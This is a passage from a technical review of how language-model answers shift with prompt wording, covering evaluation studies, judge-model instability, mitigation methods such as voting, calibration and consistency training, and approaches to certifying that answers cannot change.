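The gaps depend heavily on a few delimiters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 delimiters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 48.0% with an exclamation mark, but no more than 43.7% with any other delimiter. The standard deviations over all 30 delimiters are much smaller than the gaps, ranging from 3.7 to 8.8 points on MMLU and from 0.4 to 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge.

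The scoring method may also have contributed. Su and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's log probabilities, so they had it write an answer and used a program to find the chosen letter. They replaced their first program because it failed to read the answers correctly. If a question mark between the examples led GPT-4o to write its answers in an unexpected form, the new program could have missed correct answers too. The published scores don't separate wrong answers from correct ones that the program missed.

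### Is the problem in the model or in the scoring?

In September 2025, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 templates per test that GPT-4o had paraphrased. They scored the models with both the traditional rigid methods and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

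For multiple-choice tests, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, in which the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of letting the model write an answer. Suppose a template makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is B". The probabilities for the first token might then be 97% for "The", 1.3% for "A" and 1.2% for "B". The software records A, although the model would have written B.

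The scoring method made a large difference. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25, about what guessing would give, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that simplified expressions and recognised equivalent answers worked as well as a judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the reported sensitivity may come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

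The judge also made rankings more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates rank the models in the same order. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Test | Rigid scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
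| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template. The correlation rose to 0.90 only when the ranking also included three commercial models, probably because they were clearly better than the open models.

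Hua and colleagues have shown that rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to wording. Their evidence that little sensitivity remains once the scoring is corrected rests on average accuracy, which stays the same if as many answers flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Their human labels can reveal these flips. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, and Hua and colleagues counted the questions on which the model was right every time or wrong every time.

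| Test | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues describe this agreement as notably high. Yet even without a rigid scoring program, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA-Diamond the share was 48%, though with only 50 questions the true figure could plausibly be between about 34% and 62%.

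The small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is compatible with these flips because the test is large. In the labelled sample, 14% of the questions changed with the wording. A question that is right under k of 12 templates has a variance of (k/12)(1 − k/12), which lies between 0.076 and 0.25 for any question that changes. If the questions change independently of one another, the standard deviation of accuracy on the full test of 1,172 questions is the square root of 0.14 times that variance divided by 1,172. The result is between 0.3 and 0.55 percentage points, and Hua and colleagues measured 0.5.

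The 27% figure may understate how often answers depend on wording, because a question counts as stable even if the model gives a different wrong answer under every template. It may also be too high, because Hua and colleagues did not repeat any prompt unchanged, and some of the variation may occur even when the wording stays the same. They used greedy decoding "to ensure deterministic outputs", but greedy decoding does not guarantee them, especially on a commercial service such as the one that runs GPT-4.1-mini.

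### When the best wording depends on the question

Sadrieh measured how much of the sensitivity comes from particular combinations of question and template. The measure compares two gaps. The *local span* is the gap between the best and worst template for a single question, averaged over all questions. The *global span* is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates. The interaction fraction is

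1 − global span / local span

If one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question, the two spans are equal and the fraction is 0. In the worked example, the global span is 0 because all three wordings are equally accurate. The local span is 0.5 because half the questions go from always right to always wrong when the wording changes. The fraction is therefore 1, although the wording-by-item part is only 46% of the total variance. The two figures differ because the fraction leaves out differences in question difficulty and compares spans rather than variances.

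The interaction fraction averaged 54% over 11 tests and four models. A researcher who compares only the averages of the best and worst templates therefore misses more than half of the typical gap for a single question. The fraction exceeded 70% on ANLI and WiC. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on almost all the questions.

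The models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Sadrieh had fine-tuned all of them. The fraction was lower for the 8-billion-parameter version in both model families, at 53% against 57% for Llama and 41% against 66% for Qwen. It may be lower still in much larger models.

Sadrieh mainly scored answers by how much text they shared with a reference answer. This method penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, a weakness that Hua and colleagues criticise. Sadrieh used log-likelihood scoring only as a secondary measure, partly because it can hide sensitivity to wording. It counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, even if the model would write something else entirely. Log-likelihood scoring can err in either direction, and an operator whose product writes text should score the text it produces.

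Questions that the model always gets wrong, such as question 6 in the worked example, add no variance and can make a weak model look stable. Sadrieh therefore averages the variance between wordings only over questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template. Leaving out question 6 raises the average from 0.111 to 0.133.

### A study of medical questions

Medical advice clearly should not depend on how a question is worded, but *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides weak evidence on whether it does. The study used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Each model received the original questions, versions with replaced words and versions with rearranged sentences.

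| Version of the question | Valid responses, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% to 99.4% |
| Replaced words | 95.7% to 96.3% |
| Rearranged sentences | 93.2% to 94.8% |

Alkaeed defines this rate as the share of valid responses, but seems to present nearly the same figures as accuracy in the conclusion. The results table has no separate count of correct answers. The other measures are whether the model followed the instructions and how closely its response resembled a reference text. Alkaeed concedes that similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease, either of which can reverse the meaning of a diagnosis.

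The variants also do not reliably keep the original meaning. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used for it). Another moves "immediately" from the start of the insulin treatment to the doctor's recommendation, so the patient no longer has to begin at once. A doctor reading the variants would probably have caught both changes, but Alkaeed relied on software that scores similarity. The paper also reports no repeat runs of unchanged prompts, so some of the decline could be variation between runs.

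In one alarming case in the paper, a model correctly diagnosed a smoker's chronic lung disease, but changed its diagnosis to fluid in the lungs after the sentences were rearranged. A single case shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

### Judges and recent models

If a judge replaces rigid scoring, the wording of its instructions can affect the result. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they did not vary the instructions in that test. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the instructions, using 880 items and 25 judges. Their judges also had a harder task because they had no correct answer to compare with.

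Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge every item twice with each of two instructions that meant the same thing. For example, the judge had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and "accurate" under the other. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

Suppose a judge answers yes 90% of the time under wording A and 60% of the time under wording B. Two runs of A agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two runs of B with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, for an average of 0.67. One run of each agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Rewording therefore costs 9 percentage points of agreement. Counting every disagreement between A and B would have blamed wording for 42%. In general, the difference for one item is

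−½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of label k under the two wordings.

The formula also shows why temperature matters. If the probability of yes is 51% under one wording and 49% under the other, sampling at temperature 1 gives a difference of 0.0004. Greedy decoding always answers yes to one wording and no to the other, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. An operator should therefore measure wording sensitivity at the temperature the product will use.

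The table shows how often five of the judges changed their verdict on two of the tasks. In the coherence task, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well a summary holds together.

| Judge | Factuality, reworded | Factuality, repeated | Coherence, reworded | Coherence, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 26.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.4% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.2% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
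| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 7.8% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 0.2% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3 8B change their coherence ratings about equally often when the instruction is reworded. Llama always gives the same rating to an identical prompt, so all of its changes come from wording. DeepSeek gives a different rating to an identical prompt a quarter of the time, and rewording adds little to that. It may still be sensitive to wording, because ratings that already vary leave less room for rewording to add changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result if the model's agreement with itself on identical prompts is below 90%.

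Rigid scoring probably does not explain these changes. The judges only had to return a short label, and four of the five never gave a malformed answer on these two tasks.

Across all judges with interpretable results, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company share training methods and data, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by company before testing these averages. Only the drops on coherence and factuality then clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest drop they consider important in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

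Much of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to vary. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by a single point, but a company that accepts every summary rated 4 or higher would still see some decisions reversed.

A result for one judge may not hold when the same model runs inside other software. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the difference between these two rates, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less reliable on both.

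Of these studies, only *JudgeSense* covers models released in 2026, and only as judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with interpretable results on all four tasks, but newer models were not always more stable. Among three Qwen3 models of different sizes, the largest was not consistently the most stable. Claude Opus 4.7 ran at its default temperature because it does not support any other setting, while the other 24 judges ran at zero. The benchmark includes no OpenAI model, and the researchers dropped three flagship models because of their cost.

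There is even less evidence on reasoning models. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, lost 14.0 points of agreement on factuality and 12.4 on coherence, while Mistral Small, an ordinary model from the same company, lost 11.4 and 12.6. Reasoning before the verdict did not visibly help in this pair, but returning a label is a much shorter task than solving a competition problem or carrying out a long series of actions. *JudgeSense* did not test how often rewording a request changes the outcome of those longer tasks.

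## Making answers depend less on wording

Several methods make a model less sensitive to wording, but none removes the problem, and some can make the model ignore words that matter. Customers of a hosted model can change only the prompts they send and what they do with the answers. Anyone who has the model's weights can also retrain the model or correct its internal calculations.

### One form for every input

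Ordinary code can remove stray spaces, standardise punctuation and put every request into one template before it reaches the model. If two requests become identical this way, a server with repeatable outputs will give them the same answer. Formatting differences then stop mattering, but any errors the chosen template causes will remain. The best template also depends on the model. Sadrieh trained two small models in the same way, and the same template was best for both on only about 30% of datasets.

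Even with a fixed template, users can word the same question in different ways. *PSF-Med* (2026) tries rewriting each question about a chest X-ray as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" This suits a narrow service, but a question about whether the finding has grown since the last scan would lose its meaning.

A language model can do the rewriting when requests are less predictable. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, first have a model correct the question, then give it an automatically generated instruction for solving the corrected version. They tested this on six sets of arithmetic problems. With a plain prompt, average accuracy on the unaltered questions was 84.3%.

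| Change to the question | Plain prompt | Prompt with step-by-step examples | Correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced by homophones | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

In the first four rows, step-by-step examples alone account for more than half of the improvement. Correction and guidance help most with irrelevant sentences, though accuracy stays about 10 points lower than on unaltered questions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, object that a separate rewriting step costs time and money, and that its mistakes carry through to the answer.

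### Voting over several wordings

An operator can also ask the same question in several wordings and return the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each wording independently has a 70% chance of getting the right one. A vote of five wordings is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The answer also depends less on which wordings are chosen. Answers from two separate sets of five wordings would agree 73% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from two single wordings.

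Wordings rarely fail independently, because a hard or misleading question tends to cause errors in all of them. As a simple model of this, suppose that with probability ρ all five wordings are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two wordings is then ρ, and the vote is right with probability 0.7ρ + 0.837(1 − ρ). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

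N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective votes out of five | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 83.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 82.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 70.0% |

Adding wordings cannot raise the effective number of votes above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why. If each vote is right with probability p, the variance of the share of right votes approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero as votes are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains when a shared influence raises or lowers every voter's chance of error. In that model, if voters are right 70% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation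 of 0.3, a majority vote with unlimited voters would still be wrong about 17% of the time.

*Model Capability Dominates* tried to make errors on competition mathematics less correlated by varying the prompts. It told different voters to use different strategies, such as working backwards, and concluded that this does not work. Paraphrases differ less than strategies do, so the errors they produce are probably at least as correlated.

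Even different models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting can also make an intermittent error permanent. If a model answers a question correctly in two of five wordings, a randomly chosen wording is right 40% of the time, but the vote is always wrong. Voting also takes five times as many requests.

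### Calibration against an empty prompt

Some templates push a model towards one answer whatever the question is. *Contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this push by filling the template with a content-free input such as "N/A". In its simplest form, the method divides each answer's probability for the real question by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

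Suppose two templates ask whether a customer's message is urgent:

| Probability of "yes" | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For the message | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| For "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| For the message, after calibration | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Before calibration, the templates give opposite answers. For template 1, calibration changes the score for "yes" to 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and the score for "no" to 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.39, and both templates now give "no".

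Calibration needs a short list of possible answers and their probabilities, which some commercial services no longer return. It applies the same correction to every question asked with a given template, so it cannot fix a wording that causes trouble only with certain questions.

*Batch calibration*, a later method, replaces "N/A" with the average prediction over a batch of real inputs. The correction pushes answers towards "no" even if most of the messages in the batch really are urgent. An operator should calculate the correction once and reuse it, because recalculating it from live traffic would make one user's answer depend on other users' requests again.

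### Training on many wordings

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the same questions written in several prompt templates. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) did this for a model that labels the columns of data tables. When trained on one template, the model did worse on templates it had not seen. Adding three variant templates narrowed the gap, and training with them matched the original result using a third of the data.

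Sadrieh compared this approach with more elaborate ones on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, whose task types were absent from training. Shuffling all the templates together raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single template. Adding more templates helped, with diminishing returns. Answers to individual questions still varied with the wording about as much as they did under the other methods.

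A related paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), instead favours using one template per batch, which most reliably improved the worst template's score. For Llama-3.2-1B, that score rose from 0.210 to 0.363. The thesis trained mostly on templates that share the same expected answer, which may explain the different preference. In both works, putting every wording of a question into one batch did worse. With every method in the paper, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

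### Penalties for disagreement

PPCL, a method from 2024, adds a penalty to the usual training loss when two wordings lead to different predictions:

L = L_CE + λ · JS(p, q)

As in margin regularisation, L_CE is the usual loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. p and q are the model's average token probabilities under the two wordings, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are. If "yes" has a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under the other, with "no" taking the rest, the divergence is 0.063. If "yes" has a probability of 90% under both, the divergence is zero, even if "yes" is wrong.

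Without L_CE, nothing in the loss favours right answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained with only a consistency penalty answered "Yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that training a model to agree with itself, without labelled answers, can also make undesirable behaviour more persistent.

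In Sadrieh's tests, PPCL gave both Llama models the lowest divergence on new questions from tasks in the training data, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks with new templates. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a consistency penalty on a model that controls robots. Compared with training on paraphrases alone, the penalty changed the success rate by −2.8 or +1.2 points, depending on the penalty's strength, and neither change was statistically clear.

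*Contrastive alignment* works on hidden states, the vectors inside the model. CoIN, another method from 2024, trains the model to produce more similar vectors for two wordings of the same question than for two different questions. This worked at the position where the training was applied, after the correct answer, but most of the effect was gone at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its own answer.

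Sadrieh then moved the training target to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The vectors there separated as intended, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other, and answers to individual questions varied at least as much as before. Liu and Chu's measurements had suggested that paraphrases might give different answers because their vectors are far apart, but bringing the vectors closer together did not help in this experiment.

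### Merging conflicting gradients

During training, the gradient for each parameter determines whether to raise or lower it, and by how much. When a batch contains several wordings of a question, standard training averages their gradients. Sadrieh found that in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings had gradients with opposite signs for 57% of parameters, and that averaging shrank the gradient by about a fifth.

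The templates agree more than the 57% might suggest. If the signs were completely random, 94% of parameters would show at least one conflict across five templates. The gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Sadrieh's *Prompt-TIES* replaces the average. Suppose four wordings give one parameter the gradients 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.01.

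1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of its gradients across all parameters to zero. Suppose this removes the 0.01.
2. Add up the rest. The sum is 0.4, so the update will use the positive sign.
3. Average only the gradients with that sign: (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4.

Ordinary averaging would have given 0.10. *Prompt-DARE* changes only the first step, removing a random 20% of gradients and multiplying the others by 1.25 to compensate. Both methods need memory to store a separate gradient for each wording.

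| Method | Average score | Variation between wordings of one question |
|---|---|---|
| All templates, shuffled | 1.4 to 4.1 points above single-template training | No steady reduction |
| PPCL | Best on Llama-3.1-8B, but worse than single-template training on both Qwen models | Same pattern |
| CoIN | A simpler way of arranging the templates always matched or beat it | No steady reduction |
| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Some loss on Llama-3.2-1B, best on Qwen3-0.6B | Roughly halved on the two small models, with no advantage on the 8B models |

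Sadrieh retrained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for the larger ones. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The thesis suggests that gradients for these matrices cannot be merged one parameter at a time. But model size and training method changed together, so the comparison does not show which of them removed the benefit.

More consistent answers were not always right. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama-3.2-1B's answers had varied most between templates. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way in every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

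### CoIPO

CoIPO, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, trains on pairs of clean and noisy prompts. For each pair, it compares the model's token probabilities along the correct answer, using a prompt from another task as a contrast:

L = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ other task)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Training therefore moves the model's predictions for the noisy prompt closer to those for its clean version and further from those for the unrelated prompt. Yang and colleagues compared CoIPO with CoIN and with ordinary fine-tuning that also included noisy prompts. The noise consisted of typing errors, replaced words and distracting additions.

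| Model | Training | Clean prompts | Noisy prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, based on LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 57.3% | 54.1% | 3.2 |
| | CoIN | 61.9% | 57.8% | 4.1 |
| | CoIPO | 67.0% | 63.1% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 77.9% | 76.6% | 1.4 |
| | CoIN | 82.9% | 81.1% | 1.8 |
| | CoIPO | 83.9% | 83.3% | 0.5 |

On Alpaca, CoIPO raises accuracy about as much on clean prompts as on noisy ones, so it doesn't make the model less sensitive to noise. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks in larger Qwen2.5 models, from 6.6 points at 7 billion parameters to 1.0 at 72 billion. The training data contained the same broad kinds of noise as the test, so these results cannot show how well CoIPO handles other changes in wording.

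### Subtracting the average shift

Random changes to a prompt can shift a model's average output in one direction, even if the changes themselves average out to zero. Take a module that squares its input. For an input of 1, the output is 1. If noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, the outputs are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. For a module M, an input x and a random change δ, the shift is

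E[M(x + δ)] − M(x)

where E means the average over the random changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, propose subtracting this shift, which they call *debiasing*. In the example, subtracting 0.25 restores the average to 1, but the two outputs are still 2 apart. Debiasing therefore helps when the shift causes the errors, and does little when the spread causes them.

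The simplest version subtracts a constant from each logit. A more flexible version predicts the shift from the input, using a linear formula fitted to clean and altered prompts. The formula can be fitted without correct answers and applied without extra runs of the model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the flexible version on classification tasks, mostly ones where altered prompts had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. They altered the prompts with typing errors, markup, and invisible or look-alike characters. The table shows averages over tasks, with losses relative to the original accuracy on clean prompts.

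| Model | Change | Loss on altered prompts | Share of loss recovered | Loss on clean prompts after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

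The format tests used formats left out of the fitting, so at least some of the benefit carries over to unseen formats. But recovery varied greatly between tasks. Llama's average recovery was 20.1%, with a standard deviation of 96.6 points, and debiasing sometimes lowered accuracy on altered prompts.

Whether debiasing is worthwhile depends on what share of prompts are altered. Based on these averages, the gain for Qwen3-8B outweighs the loss on clean prompts once about 15% of prompts have an unusual format. For the same to be true of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the prompts would need to contain text errors.

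For written answers, Zhou and colleagues corrected vectors inside the model rather than its logits. On GSM8K, text changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 34.3 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of that drop, while one at layer 32 made the drop 80% larger. Debiasing also strengthened the certificates the team could calculate. None of these experiments tested ordinary paraphrases.

### Testing whether an added "not" still changes the answer

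A model can become less sensitive to wording by ignoring part of the prompt. Even without these remedies, models miss important changes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) added a negation to prompts that models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and less often when they had been more confident in the original answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), models wrote programs from descriptions in which one edit reversed the task, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum. Only 54% of the programs followed the edit.

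*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* checks for this problem by giving robots the wrong instruction. If a robot completes its task equally often with the right instruction and the wrong one, its stability under paraphrasing shows only that the instruction has little effect. *PSF-Med* makes a similar check on a medical model. Switching off one of the model's internal features cut the share of answers that changed with rewording from 15.6% to 10.8%. Swapping the image then changed the answer slightly more often than before, so the model had not become steadier by ignoring the image.

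An operator can test a remedy with groups of three prompts. This group is for a shop that refunds parcels only if they fail to arrive:

| Version | Customer's message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My parcel has arrived. | No refund |
| Reworded | The parcel I ordered has been delivered. | No refund |
| Changed meaning | My parcel has not arrived. | Refund |

A group counts as passed only if all three answers are right. A model that always refuses refunds gives the same answer to every rewording, but passes no groups. If each question has several rewordings, the operator can require the answers to all of them to be right, as *Hallucination-R1* (2026) does in its measure of robust accuracy.

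The test should include other edits that reverse the correct answer, such as changing "after" to "before" or raising an amount to just over a limit. It should also include questions that the model answers confidently, and wordings and edits that were not used to choose or train the remedy. People need to check that each edit changes the correct answer.

The operator runs the same groups of prompts before and after applying the remedy, and counts the changed-meaning prompts that the model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong. If no such losses occur among 300 independently chosen changed-meaning prompts, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 1%. If more rewordings pass but fewer changed-meaning prompts do, the remedy has made the model less sensitive to meaning as well as to wording.

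## Proving that a model's answer cannot change

A certificate establishes that a model's answer will not change across a stated set of prompts, including those nobody has sent. A test shows only what the model did with the prompts it received. Researchers can produce a certificate by testing the whole set, bounding the numbers inside the network, taking a vote among the model's answers to randomly altered prompts, or deriving it from assumptions about the model. None of these methods yet works for a current large model when users can reword their prompts freely.

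### What a certificate has to name

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

where f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the property that the output must have. Methods that rely on random samples also have to state a confidence. For the shop that refunds only parcels that fail to arrive, a full statement might look like this:

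| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and deployment | These weights in BF16, on this GPU type and software version, with batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding |
| Set of inputs | "My parcel has arrived", with up to two words replaced from a fixed list of synonyms |
| Property | The answer is "No refund" |
| Confidence | Certain, or wrong with probability at most 0.1% |

A proof has to account for the server that runs the model, because if the server isn't batch-invariant, one prompt can have several outputs and the proof must hold for all of them. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic holds on a real server only if rounding errors are too small to eliminate the margin the proof guarantees.

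The set is usually a neighbourhood of one prompt. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this property *local robustness* and note that it is the one researchers study most. A certificate for one customer's message doesn't cover the next customer's, so the operator has to produce another. A certificate that proves only that the answer stays the same doesn't rule out a wrong answer.

A method is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it also always determines whether a claim is true. Most methods for large networks are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify an answer even when it cannot change.

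### Testing every variant

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input in the set. Suppose a prompt has 30 words and each has 20 acceptable synonyms. The number of variants with exactly j changed words is C(30, j) × 20ʲ, where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 30 positions.

| Words changed | Variants | Time at 1,000 prompts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Under a second |
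| 2 | 174,000 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 32.5 million | 9 hours |
| 4 | 4.4 billion | 51 days |
| Any number | About 5 × 10³⁹ | Longer than the age of the universe |

Two changed words are easy to cover and three are affordable for an important prompt. Beyond that, the method soon becomes impractical.

Passing every test is a proof only if inference repeats exactly. Jones ran 256 school mathematics problems through Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8, and 2.3% of the answers changed. Even at a thousandth of that rate, about four of the 174,000 two-word variants would change. The operator therefore needs batch-invariant kernels or batches of a fixed shape.

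An operator who cannot get exact repetition could instead record the margin at every token. The flip condition implies that no token can change if every margin exceeds 2d, where d is the most that any logit can move. But d has to be a proven limit, not just the largest shift seen in a test.

Standardising spaces and capitals before the prompt reaches the model reduces the number of prompts that must be run, because one run then covers every variant that differs only in those respects. The operator then has to prove that a few lines of code turn those variants into the same prompt, which is much easier than proving that the network gives them all the same answer.

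The list of synonyms also needs checking, because two replacements that are harmless separately can change the meaning when combined, and the right answer may then change too.

### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Bounds through the network can cover infinitely many inputs without running the model on each. The simplest kind uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that a function's output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If the lead of the top logit over every rival has Lipschitz constant L, and the margin is m, the top token cannot change while the input moves less than

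m / L

The toy customer-service agent has a margin of 1.15. With L = 10, its choice would be safe within a distance of 0.115.

Standard attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs. An example is attention over three tokens that are single numbers, x, a and −a, where each token serves as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is an average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to exp(x²), exp(ax) and exp(−ax). At x = 0, each weight is one third. If x rises slightly, weight moves from −a to a, and the output rises (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as x. That factor is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. It grows without limit as a increases, because attention multiplies tokens together.

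Real token vectors come from a finite table, so a constant exists for the inputs that can occur, but it may be very large. Jones examined Qwen2.5-0.5B with a small vector added to its internal state, and found a point where a tiny change in one input vector could grow 154,000-fold by the final vector. The model also uses its token vectors to compute the logits, and these vectors are up to 1.21 apart, so a bound on the margin needs a constant of at least 1.21 × 154,000, or about 186,000. With that constant, a margin of 1.15 guarantees that the top token stays the same only if the input moves by less than about 0.000006. Replacing one token can move the input by up to 1.21, which is nearly 200,000 times as far.

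Most inputs are far less sensitive than the worst one. Jones also used a worst-case constant to calculate a temperature above which the feedback loop of averaged tokens cannot be chaotic. That temperature is at least 2,700, but the chaos observed without the added vector ended at about 1.9.

### Intervals and linear bounds

*Interval propagation* tracks a range for every number in the network instead of using a single worst-case constant. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −3 and 2. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the top logit's range ends up entirely above the range of every other logit, the answer cannot change.

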